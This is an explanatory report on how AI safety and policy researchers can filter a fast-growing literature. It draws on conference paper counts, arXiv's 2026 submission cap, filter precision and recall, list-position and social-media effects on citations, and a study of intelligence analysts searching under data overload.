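# How AI safety and policy researchers can decide what to read, ignore or delegate

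## How fast the literature grows, and how a filter is measured

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or goals that their makers did not intend. AI policy research covers the laws, standards and institutions that affect these systems. Work in both fields appears at machine-learning conferences, on preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review), in company reports and think-tank briefs, and on blogs and forums. Nobody reads all of it, so every researcher does some form of triage, which here means deciding what to do with an item before reading it in full.

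A researcher can read an item in full, ignore it or delegate it. Ignoring it means that neither the researcher nor anyone acting for them looks at it further. Delegating it means that a colleague, a newsletter editor or a machine reads it and returns a summary or a recommendation. People make most of these choices in seconds, from a title. They also ignore many papers without noticing, because they never see them.

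### Safety papers at the large conferences

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general conferences in machine learning, accepted 9 AI safety papers in 2019. In 2026 they accepted 999, not yet counting NeurIPS. Over the whole period, safety papers made up 4.2% of accepted papers (2,328 of 55,794).

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
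| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the count depends on how the model separated safety from neighbouring subjects such as fairness. The count also leaves out work that never went through these conferences, such as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. A great deal of safety work appears only in those forms, and newsletters and annual reviews cover some of it. Policy researchers would find particularly little in the proceedings. Of the 2,328 papers, 26 are on policy and governance and 8 on strategy and forecasting, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

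A common shortcut is to follow only the organisations one already knows, but this would leave out most of the 2026 papers. Of the 954 with retrievable text, only 150 had a link, through an author's affiliation or an acknowledgment, to any safety organisation, training programme or funder on a curated list. In 2019 the figure was 5 of 9. The search missed roughly a tenth of affiliations, but even after correcting for that, more than four-fifths of the 2026 papers had no such link. These counts don't measure quality, and some of the unlinked papers surely cover narrow topics with little bearing on severe risks. A researcher who follows only known groups is assuming that this is true of most of them, usually without having checked.

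### arXiv's cap on submissions

Machine-learning researchers usually post their papers first on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit on submissions, reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September total roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

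From 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore limited every submitter, in every subject, to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Before then, moderators slowed down unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. Boboris called the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to ask of authors who use AI. In a statement to the technology site 404 Media (Gault, 2026), Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed the problem on a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers while other people's work waits for days or weeks.

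The cap followed several other restrictions. As Gault recounts, in late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced year-long bans for people who submit AI slop. For safety and policy readers, the rule on reviews and position papers probably matters more than the cap, since much policy argument takes those forms and now has to appear elsewhere.

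Critics objected to the limit at once. Avasthi (2026) argued that if a small share of authors causes the strain, the remedy should fall on them, not on a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. Rejected papers count toward the limit, but only the submitter's allowance is used, so a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated papers) can rotate submission among co-authors. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expected large collaborations to get around the limit in the same way. Avasthi's deeper complaint is that arXiv has restricted the scientific record to what its volunteers have time to handle. The proposed alternative is automated checking, in which submissions that link to raw data, code and version histories would go through quickly, and those that must be taken on trust would wait.

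Most of the evidence on who writes the extra papers also counts against a limit per person. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026) examined mathematics, where submissions without a computer-science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. The number of papers equals the number of distinct authors, times the papers per author, divided by the authors per paper, so the growth can be split exactly into those parts. About two-thirds of it came from additional authors. The average number of authors per paper also fell, from 2.33 to 2.09. As a deliberate experiment, an AI agent gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction. For computer science, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in papers to growth in the number of publishing authors, whether measured on arXiv, among ICLR submissions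 or in the DBLP bibliography.

Boboris, by contrast, described a sharp rise in submissions per author. The accounts are compatible if the prolific authors' papers mostly fail moderation, because such papers would fill the volunteers' queue but never enter the public metadata. In that case the cap may well relieve moderators, but it will do little for readers.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Nobody knows what the total would have been without the cap.

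The 2026 surge in arXiv submissions took place mostly outside the fields that AI safety researchers watch. Contaldi counted 6,008 papers in September 2026 under cs.AI (artificial intelligence) and 5,730 under cs.LG (machine learning), with some papers in both. Submissions to cs.AI had been growing at 47% a year since 2022 and stayed close to that trend in 2026. At Contaldi's yearly rates, cs.AI submissions roughly double in two years. Avasthi gives a more than sixfold rise in cs.AI over two years, and Gault applies a sixfold rise to computer science as a whole. Contaldi's figures are the safer guide because they come with a stated method and counts for each category.

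### An older trend, and a dispute about it

The literature was growing long before language models could write papers. NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). The best-known account for science as a whole is *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024), by Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues. They counted articles in journals indexed by both Scopus and Web of Science, the two main citation databases. The total rose 47%, from about 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, while the number of working scientists grew slowly if at all. The paper puts annual growth at 5.6%, though its own totals imply about 6.6%. Two publishers that rely heavily on special issues, MDPI and Frontiers, contributed about 27% and 11% of the increase.

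Frontiers disputed the method while the study was still a preprint. In *Bad bibliometrics don't add up for research*, Fenter (2024), the publisher's executive editor, wrote that growth between 2013 and 2022 was linear rather than exponential, and that new doctorates are a poor stand-in for active researchers, whose numbers had risen. Fenter also objected that Hanson and colleagues had scraped data from websites and embargoed it, so outsiders could not check the findings.

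In their response to Fenter's post, Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the article totals came from public sources and that only the data on special issues and processing times were scraped. The team could not release the scraped data because publishers own it, but journal reviewers had access. An exponential curve fitted slightly better than a straight line (an R² of 0.97 against 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit). The team had also tried UNESCO's figures for full-time researchers in place of doctorates and found the same widening gap.

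Ten yearly data points can do little to distinguish slow exponential growth from linear growth, and the difference hardly matters to someone deciding what to read. The dispute over researcher numbers matters more. If papers are multiplying because authors are, as the recent computer-science data indicate, the field as a whole may have as many readers per paper as before, but each researcher has more papers to read and no more time to read them. A growing field can therefore keep up with its own output only by dividing the reading, which is a reason to take delegation seriously. Fenter, who defended the growth, conceded that output had long exceeded what one researcher can take in, and argued that nobody can predict which findings will prove useful later. That is a fair argument for publishing them all, but it doesn't help a researcher decide which to read.

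Surveys give a rough idea of how much one person can read. Carol Tenopir, an information scientist at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues asked American university scientists and social scientists how many scholarly articles they read. Respondents estimated an average of 27 a month in 2005 and 22 a month, or about 264 a year, in 2012. Both surveys predate the present surge in papers, and an article counted as read if the respondent went beyond the title and abstract into the body. At the 2012 rate, a researcher who read nothing else would need almost four years to get through the safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026.

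Volume also makes each decision harder. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how extra submissions leave evaluators less attention for each paper, while easily produced linguistic polish makes good presentation a weaker sign of good work. Skipping badly written papers is therefore a less effective filter than it was. Redundant studies add to the load. Among 3,465 studies of selected questions in one American health survey, 411 effectively repeated others.

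### Recall, precision and the number needed to read

A filter is anything that selects which new work reaches the reader, such as a keyword alert, a well-informed colleague, or a language model used for screening. Screening means judging from titles and abstracts which papers to read in full. The same few measures apply to all filters.

Suppose 1,000 new items appear in a month and 20 of them are relevant to a particular researcher. The base rate, the share of items that are relevant before any filtering, is 2%. The researcher uses a filter with a recall of 90%, which means it finds 90% of the relevant items. So 18 of the 20 get through, and the other 2 are misses, which are relevant items that the filter rejected or the reader never saw.

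The filter also passes some irrelevant items. If it passes 5% of the 980, that adds 49 false alarms, and the researcher has 67 items to read, of which 18 are relevant. Precision, the share of passed items that are relevant, is 18 divided by 67, or 27%. The number needed to read is 1 divided by precision, so the researcher reads an average of 3.7 items to find a relevant one. The term "false alarm" also covers an item that a reader believed although it did not deserve belief, an error that usually does more harm than a wasted half-hour.

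The stream contains 49 irrelevant items for every relevant one. At that base rate, even a small error rate lets through many irrelevant items. If a filter catches nine in ten relevant items and lets through only one in twenty of the others, nearly three-quarters of what it delivers is still irrelevant.

In the next case, the stream doubles, but the number of relevant items stays at 20 and the filter and its settings do not change. The last column assumes that the researcher still has time for only 67 items and picks them at random from whatever the filter passes.

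| Items in stream | Base rate | Relevant items passed | False alarms | Precision | Number needed to read | Relevant items found if only 67 are read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 3.7 | 18 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 18 | 99 | 15% | 6.5 | about 10 of 20 |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 18 | 199 | 8% | 12.1 | about 6 of 20 |

The filter works as well as it did before, but a researcher who reads everything it passes needs more time as the literature grows. Most people have fixed reading hours, so they miss more relevant papers instead. These misses are easy to overlook because the researcher still reads as much as last year.

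The general relation is short. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of irrelevant items that the filter wrongly passes:

number needed to read = 1 + (f / r) × (1 − b) / b

When b is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of false alarms per useful item. To get back to 3.7 after the first doubling, the researcher would have to cut f from 5% to about 2.5%. Tightening the filter usually lowers recall somewhat, because it next drops relevant papers with dull titles.

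If the relevant items had doubled along with the stream, to 40 in 2,000, precision would have stayed at 27%, but the pile to read would have grown to 134 items. Which case applies depends on how narrow the researcher's interest is. For someone who counts any safety paper as relevant, the base rate at the big conferences rose from 0.3% to 8.3% in seven years, which makes filtering easier but leaves too many papers to read them all. Someone who works on AI control (methods for keeping a model safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm) would have found 9 papers under that heading among all 55,794.

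Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is also useless for comparing filters when base rates are low. The filter in the example is right about 949 of 1,000 items, but a filter that rejected everything would be right about 980.

The same reasoning can be used to check the count of safety papers, because that count also comes from a filter. The language model labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019. Even if all 9 labels were wrong, the model wrongly passed only about 0.3% of that year's papers. At that rate, it would have wrongly passed fewer than 40 papers in 2026, when it labelled 999 as safety, so a constant error rate cannot explain the growth. The error rate may have risen, because far more papers now deal with language models and are close to the boundary of what counts as safety, but it would have had to rise very sharply to account for the increase.

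Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because the reader sees the false alarms but not the misses, which are among the rejected items that nobody reads. A researcher can look for misses by reading a random sample of the rejects, but when misses are rare, the sample will often contain none. In the example, the filter rejects 933 items, 2 of them relevant. A researcher who checked 100 of the rejects at random would find neither miss about four times in five, and would probably conclude that the filter missed nothing.

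## How list order and popularity decide which papers get read

Most researchers find new papers in a list, such as an email alert, a page of search results or a social media feed. Readers give the first item extra attention because of its place in the list, whatever its quality. This position effect filters what they read, although nobody chose it as a filter. Readers rarely notice what they miss, because they don't go back to look for the papers they passed over.

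The effect of list order on which papers get read is hard to measure in most lists, because the people or programs that order them usually try to put the best items at the top. The clearest evidence comes from a list whose order was nearly accidental.

### The NBER's weekly email

The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issues economics papers before journals publish them. Every Monday it emails a list of the week's new papers, about 20 on average, to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015 the order followed the papers' serial numbers, which depended on when each paper cleared administrative checks, for example on its authors' funding disclosures. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, compared papers within the same week's email. Those in first place got 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. (These are coefficients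 from regressions on logarithms. Exact conversion gives about 39%, 34% and 31%.)

If the order of the list is accidental, the papers in first place over 104 weeks should be about as good, on average, as the rest. Position is then the only systematic difference between them, and the extra citations for first place can't be explained by an editor's good judgment. Feenberg and colleagues tested this as far as they could and found that neither a highly cited author nor the number of authors predicted a paper's rank. The day of submission and the length of the checks did, so they held both constant in their regressions. No author had ever asked the employee who compiled the list for a better place.

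The effect on views is firmly established. The effect on citations is less certain, with a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50%. Expertise did little to reduce the effect on readers, since first place raised views and downloads almost as much among subscribers with university email addresses as among all subscribers.

The last paper in the email also got 10% more views and 17% more downloads than its neighbours. The 2015 version by Feenberg and colleagues reported more citations for it too, but in the published version that gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If readers had worked down the list until they were tired or had found enough, or had mistaken rank for quality, the last paper would have got the least attention. Feenberg and colleagues think skimming fits best, with readers who are short of time looking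 at a few prominent places, including the end of the list. They concede that no test so far separates the explanations cleanly. On any of them, a paper in the middle of a long list is easy to miss.

The NBER now randomises the order. The researchers recommended either this or an ordering algorithm that accounts for the bias in their summary for the economics site VoxEU. Randomising is fairer to authors but helps readers less, because they still see some papers first and presumably still favour them.

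Journal issues show a similar pattern. *The Visibility Premium* (Kok, Lippi and Becker, 2026) studied 1,456 articles in the *Economic Journal*. Articles placed seventh to ninth in an issue received 20% fewer citations over two years than the first three, and 28% fewer over five years. Earlier articles kept their advantage during the roughly nine years when the journal ordered articles alphabetically, which should have little to do with their quality.

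### arXiv's daily lists

Authors can influence where their papers appear in arXiv's daily lists. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) studied the physics lists from 2002 to 2004. Each entry included the full abstract, and only two entries fitted on a screen. Papers appeared roughly in order of submission, with a daily deadline of 16:00 US Eastern time, so a paper submitted a minute after the deadline would come near the top of the next day's list. Astrophysicists clearly knew all this, because they submitted five times as many papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half-hour.

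Astrophysics papers listed first had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down the list. Some of that gap reflects self-promotion, since authors might seek the top spot mainly for their best work. The rest comes from the visibility of the top spot.

Haque and Ginsparg used submission times to separate the effect of list position from the effect of authors seeking the top spot. They treated a paper submitted within ten minutes of the deadline as a deliberate bid for first place. They assumed that authors who submitted more than thirty minutes after the deadline did not care about position, and they excluded the papers in between. Some of the later papers still reached first place, because few people had rushed to submit that day or because arXiv had removed an earlier paper. Astrophysics had 147 of these accidental first places and 510 deliberate ones. The median citation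 count of the accidental first-place papers was still 44% higher than that of papers lower on the list.

| Field | Extra citations, all first-placed papers | Extra citations, first by accident | Extra early downloads, all first-placed papers | Extra early downloads, first by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
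| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

A paper held its position in the list for only one day, and the site didn't show that position afterward, but it still correlated with the paper's citation count years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers on the first day lead to a few early citations, which bring in more readers and further citations.

Authors who promoted their own papers were good judges of which ones would matter to others, though. Astrophysics papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, against 9 for those submitted after the first half-hour. Some arXiv users opposed randomising the lists for this reason. The top of the list also included some papers that were only there by luck.

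Accidental list positions are less random on arXiv than at the NBER, because the hour at which people submit depends on where they live. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that papers from Europe and Asia were more common in the middle of the lists. Across all positions, Asian papers had a median citation count about 30% lower than European and North American ones, though in the middle of the high-energy physics lists they did no worse. But location cannot explain the whole effect of position. Among European papers alone, those in first place by accident had a median of 12 citations in both branches of high-energy physics, against 8 and 6 for papers in the middle. Among Asian theory papers there was no difference.

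The same study found that papers listed last in high-energy physics also got a boost in downloads and citations, almost as large as the boost for papers that came first by accident. About 85% of computer scientists who read the lists on the web at that time used a page that showed each day's papers in the reverse of the email's order. Two colleagues who follow the same source through different pages may therefore miss different papers, which is a small reason to compare notes.

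### Papers shared on social media

Many machine-learning researchers find papers through people who post about them. *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 8,000 papers shared on X by two prominent accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. It matched each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and by authors with similar citation records. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the unshared papers matched with them. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

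These gaps are larger than the one in the NBER's email but are weaker evidence of causation. Random order balances every trait of the papers, including unmeasured ones, while matching balances only the traits in the data. The two influencers chose what to post, usually within a day or a week of a paper's release, and presumably picked papers that looked exciting, which might have received the extra citations anyway.

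Weissburg and colleagues used peer-review scores to address this problem. In the 939 pairs that had scores, reviewers rated shared and unshared papers about equally. The team also corrected for hidden differences by subtracting any advantage the shared papers had in review scores from their advantage in citations, assuming that sharing a paper doesn't change its score. The estimated effect of sharing shrank but stayed above zero. This correction works only if reviewers and citing authors reward the same hidden qualities, and they may not. For instance, convenient software can attract hundreds of citations without impressing a reviewer.

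*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024) reports a randomised trial by Branch, Côté and nine other scientists, who had about 15,000 Twitter followers each on average. Every month for ten months, each scientist received five random papers from one life-science journal and tweeted about one of them, also chosen at random. This produced 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls. In the five journals with download data, the tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the day after. Three years later, they had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

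Branch and colleagues also reviewed earlier trials:

| Trial | Papers | Citations of promoted papers | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years, not significant | Journal's accounts had few followers |
| Cardiology | 694 | 12% more | Promoted papers were also free to read for a day |
| Thoracic surgery | 112 | Rise of 3.1 against 0.7 after one year | An outside reanalysis found no benefit |
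| Headache medicine | 48 | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database | Full publicity campaign, not only tweets |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | 7% to 12% more, not significant | Too few papers to detect so small a gain |

The thoracic surgery result attracted the most attention. Phil Davis reported on it in *Intention to Tweet* (2020) and later carried out the reanalysis, but the researchers who ran the trial stood by their data. The other four trials' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Each found a gain of about 10%, and most were too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect the larger of their two estimated effects, and 770 to detect the smaller. Tweeting may well increase citations modestly, but the trials make it unlikely that ordinary tweets double them, because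 an effect that large would have been hard to miss.

Economists report somewhat larger effects. Onder, Schweitzer and colleagues, in *Twitter and citations*, estimate that at least one tweet raises a paper's citations by 16% to 25%. They used Twitter activity about VoxEU columns as a source of variation in attention instead of randomising, so their estimate depends on the assumption that this variation affects citations only through tweets. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media and Job Market Success*, ran a randomised experiment. They tweeted 519 papers by economists looking for academic jobs and had prominent economists repost a random half with a comment. The reposted papers got 442% more views than the rest, and their authors received one more campus interview invitation on average.

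The difference probably comes from who sees the paper and who recommends it. Many NBER subscribers write economics papers and could cite what they read, while many followers of large Twitter accounts are members of the public who don't write papers. The two machine-learning influencers have far bigger audiences than the scientists in the trials, and their field uses Twitter more. Their effect could therefore be larger than 10%, though nobody has tested this in a randomized trial.

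### Large fields and old favourites

Readers who cannot keep up also fall back on well-known papers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and argues that new ideas are less likely to catch on when a field publishes too much.

Chu and Evans argue that overloaded readers and reviewers don't have time to consider a new idea on its merits, so they classify it by how it relates to famous work. Authors respond by tying their papers to that work, which then collects even more citations. Chu and Evans also compare the field as a whole to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, a single one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far. Similarly, a new paper needs time to pass from one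 group of readers to the next, and in a crowded field other new papers draw those readers away first.

Electrical and electronic engineering, one of the largest subjects, shows how attention became concentrated as output grew:

| Papers published per year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations going to the top 1% | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
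| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Chu and Evans also compared the rankings of a field's 50 most-cited papers in successive years. The correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept their citation rates, while those just outside the top 1% lost about 17% a year. Papers that reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in small fields but less than one in the largest, which suggests that a paper there that doesn't become famous at once never will. The share of papers that disrupted earlier work, in the sense that later authors cited them without also citing their sources, fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000.

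Fields usually grow as they age, and an older field may have a settled set of classics for reasons unrelated to its size. Chu and Evans say in their supplementary information that they cannot rule this out directly, but they did compare each subject with itself over time, adjusting for the calendar year. In that comparison, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The raw figures imply a rise of roughly 0.25 per tenfold increase. Size therefore still seems to matter, but differences between fields and the passage of time account for well over half of the raw pattern.

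In a further test of individual authors in electrical engineering, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1% when the field was ten times larger. Experienced researchers changed their citing habits too, so the shift did not come only from newcomers.

At the rate of September 2026, arXiv's artificial intelligence category would receive about 72,000 papers a year, near the top of the range Chu and Evans studied. AI safety, with 999 papers at two large conferences in 2026, is closer to the bottom. If field size is what matters, a good new safety paper has a reasonable chance of gradually finding its readers, provided they follow the safety literature and not only the most popular AI papers.

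AI search may push slightly the other way. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared readers who reached arXiv through Bing and through Google, before and after Bing added an AI chat tool in February 2023. Bing's users shifted towards newer and less-cited papers. Researchers who began to write with language models also cited papers that were, on average, about four months newer and had 2% fewer citations. These changes are small and come from early tools.

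### Which quick signals still work

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether polished writing is still a sign of good research. They estimated from the wording of abstracts which preprints were written with help from a language model, and scored each text's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among preprints without signs of such help, but with a lower chance among the rest. The same reversal appeared with promotional language and in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024.

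The measure covers only one aspect of style, and a paper can be clear and well argued without long words. The detector used abstracts and missed model-written text that authors had edited heavily, and the data end in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived. Even so, dense and confident prose is now weak evidence of a paper's quality if the reader doesn't know how it was written. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will rely more on famous names and institutions instead. In AI safety, that habit would lead readers to overlook many papers, since most of the 2026 conference papers have no visible link to a known safety organisation.

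What other people do with a paper may be more informative. Programmers share code on GitHub, where users can star projects they like or copy them to build on. In *GitScholar*, Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026) linked 444,000 GitHub projects to the AI papers mentioned in their introductory files. They then trained a model to predict which 1,000 of 94,525 new papers would have the most citations a year after publication. Adding GitHub activity to data on a paper's citations and authors raised precision by up to 12 percentage points. The gain was largest one to two weeks after publication, when papers have few citations. At that stage, GitHub activity predicted success at least as well as the authors' records did.

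In data from 2019, Twitter likes had almost no correlation with citations a year later, while GitHub stars had a correlation of about 0.26. The correlation for stars has since risen to 0.37, but Guandalino and colleagues had no recent Twitter data to update the comparison.

Almost every AI paper in the top 1% by citations was mentioned on GitHub within a year. Skipping papers without a mention would miss hardly any of the top papers, but it would remove only 23% of all papers. A reader looking for that top 1% would still have to read about 77 papers to find each one, instead of 100. The filter would work less well in a paper's first week, because some mentions come months later. It also suits some kinds of work much better than others. Almost half of the most-cited physics papers never appeared on GitHub, and a paper on liability law or the theory of deceptive AI usually has no code for anyone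 to star. People can also buy or fake stars. Guandalino and colleagues recommend the method for roughly ranking large numbers of papers, not for judging any single one.

All of these studies measure success by citations or publication, but citations record attention. Researchers cite papers to criticise them, to signal which school they belong to, or because a paper happened to be at the top of a list. A model that predicts citations well will also favour papers cited for these reasons. Haque and Ginsparg warned that steering readers towards popular articles, which makes money for shops and news sites, may serve readers of a scholarly site badly. An AI agent that copies popular choices would narrow a researcher's reading in the same way.

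Early popularity is a reasonable guide to what colleagues will be discussing next year, but a poor guide to whether a result is true and not always a good guide to whether a paper is useful. The arXiv papers that people kept downloading for longest were often reviews and lecture notes, many of which had few citations.

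## Ten intelligence analysts, 2,000 reports and a few hours

Researchers with a question usually search for papers instead of waiting for a list. They have to decide quickly which words to type, how many results are too many, which titles to open and when to stop. In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) watched ten professional intelligence analysts make these decisions, then traced errors in the analysts' conclusions to what they had and hadn't read.

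The analysts had 7 to 30 years' experience, and their managers had chosen them as some of the best in their divisions. None specialised in the subject. Each had three to four hours to find out when and why a European rocket was lost in 1996 and what the immediate effects were. They then gave a spoken briefing. Two researchers observed and filmed them as they worked and thought aloud. Their software had keyword search, a list of titles and dates, and a text editor for notes.

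The rocket was the first Ariane 5, which was carrying four Cluster scientific satellites when it broke up and destroyed itself less than a minute after lift-off on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4. A figure for horizontal velocity was too large for the software, so the main and backup guidance units both shut down and sent out diagnostic data. The flight computer treated these data as flight information and swung the engine nozzles, which threw the rocket off course.

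About 60% of the roughly 2,000 documents in the database were useful, in that they dealt with the accident's causes or effects. Another 35% gave background, and 5% were irrelevant, including articles about women named Ariane. The researchers rated nine documents, less than 0.5% of the total, as "high-profit", meaning detailed accounts from credible sources. None of the nine appeared before the official inquiry released its report, six weeks after the accident.

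### From 725 results to three documents

Participant 5's first search, for the European Space Agency, returned 725 documents. The analyst looked at three articles to find the date of the accident, then limited the search to documents from after 1 June 1996, which left 419. The analyst did no more searches and used titles and dates to choose 28 documents to open. Of these, 24 were relevant, and the analyst relied mainly on three.

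One of the three was an *Aerospace Daily* article published two days after the accident, which participant 5 called "remarkably good". Yet Patterson and colleagues use an article with the same title and date as an example of a poor source, because it appeared too early to be accurate. The published figures for this analyst also conflict. In the text, all three documents are high-profit and the analyst opened six high-profit documents in total, but in the tables these figures are one and two. The tables are probably right, since the early article is not on the researchers' list of nine high-profit documents.

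The other analysts worked similarly. Each settled on a single list of 22 to 419 documents, opened 4 to 29 of them and relied on 1 to 4. When a list seemed too long, they usually added a search word, and nobody broadened a search. Participant 9 cut 250 results to 42 by adding "lost", then to 29 by adding "rocket". None of the nine high-profit documents was among those 29, because an article can explain the accident fully without using both words. Some analysts said aloud that they should search again, but didn't. They would have lost their marked documents and screen layout if they had started a new search.

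Narrowing the search too early explains only half of what the analysts missed. Eight analysts each had nine high-profit documents to find, making 72 chances in all. Their final searches missed 29 and returned 43, but the analysts opened only 14 of those, passing over the other 29 when they chose among titles. The titles were little help. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a one-paragraph abstract, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software", published four days later, was among the best documents. All the analysts missed some of the nine without knowing it, much as lawyers in an earlier study overestimated the share of relevant documents they had found.

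### Two groups of four

These figures cover eight analysts because the researchers excluded two. A fuller account of the study, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), gives the reasons. One analyst had analysed the loss of a different satellite, about which the database held little. The other, who had 30 years' experience, needed printed documents to compare side by side and mark discrepancies, and did not finish because the printer was broken. The eight included had 7 to 18 years' experience.

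Four of them relied on at least one high-profit document, and four did not. The researchers checked each briefing against 20 points about the accident.

| Analyst | Minutes spent | Results in final search | High-profit results | Documents opened | High-profit documents opened | Inaccurate statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relied on high-profit documents** | | | | | | |
| 2 | 73 | 161 | 6 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
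| 4 | 68 | 169 | 7 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 | 419 | 7 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 73 | 66 | 7 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 78 | 204 | 7 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| **Did not** | | | | | | |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 32 | 184 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 194 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 44 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 32 | 107 | 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Members of the first group got an average of 9 points right, against 7.5 in the second group, so they did not avoid errors by saying less. (The paper prints 11 for the first group, but the members' individual scores average 9.) Patterson and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to persistence. They found little support for nine other explanations, including years of experience, search technique and prior knowledge.

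A comparison of eight people who were not randomly assigned to groups can show that experienced professionals make such errors, and how, but not that another 45 minutes would have prevented the errors. Anyone who opens more documents is more likely to find good ones, but careful people may also both read longer and speak more cautiously. Prior knowledge may also have affected the results, since two analysts in the first group knew before they started that software was to blame and nobody in the second group did.

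The statistics are weak too. Three people made all six inaccurate statements, and a random split into two groups of four would put all three in the same group one time in seven. The researchers reported a probability of 3%, but they had run several such tests and called the results suggestive. The first group had a perfect record only when counting what people said aloud. Participant 7 made an error in a written briefing, and *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst* (Patterson, Woods and colleagues, 2001) gives the totals as one error for the first group and six for the second.

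The errors fit the use of "1996" as a search word better than they fit the time spent. Participants 3, 6 and 9, who made all six errors, had each typed it, which favoured documents from that year. Only 14% to 27% of their results were from later years, compared with 33% to 44% for the four others whose results the researchers dated. Participant 8 was as quick as the rest of the second group but did not type "1996", and made no inaccurate statements. This could be a coincidence, and participant 8 also took care to say "it was reported that", but a search word that looks harmless can filter out corrections published later.

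### Where the errors came from

Some errors came from assumptions that are usually true. Participant 3 stated that insurance would cover the loss of the satellites, as it often does, but these were uninsured. Participant 9 blamed a mechanical fault, the usual cause of a launch failure. Participant 9's main source was a newspaper article from the day after the accident, when nobody yet knew the cause. Participant 9 had also opened a November 1997 article that mentioned the software failure, but only skimmed it, perhaps because it was mainly about the rocket's second flight.

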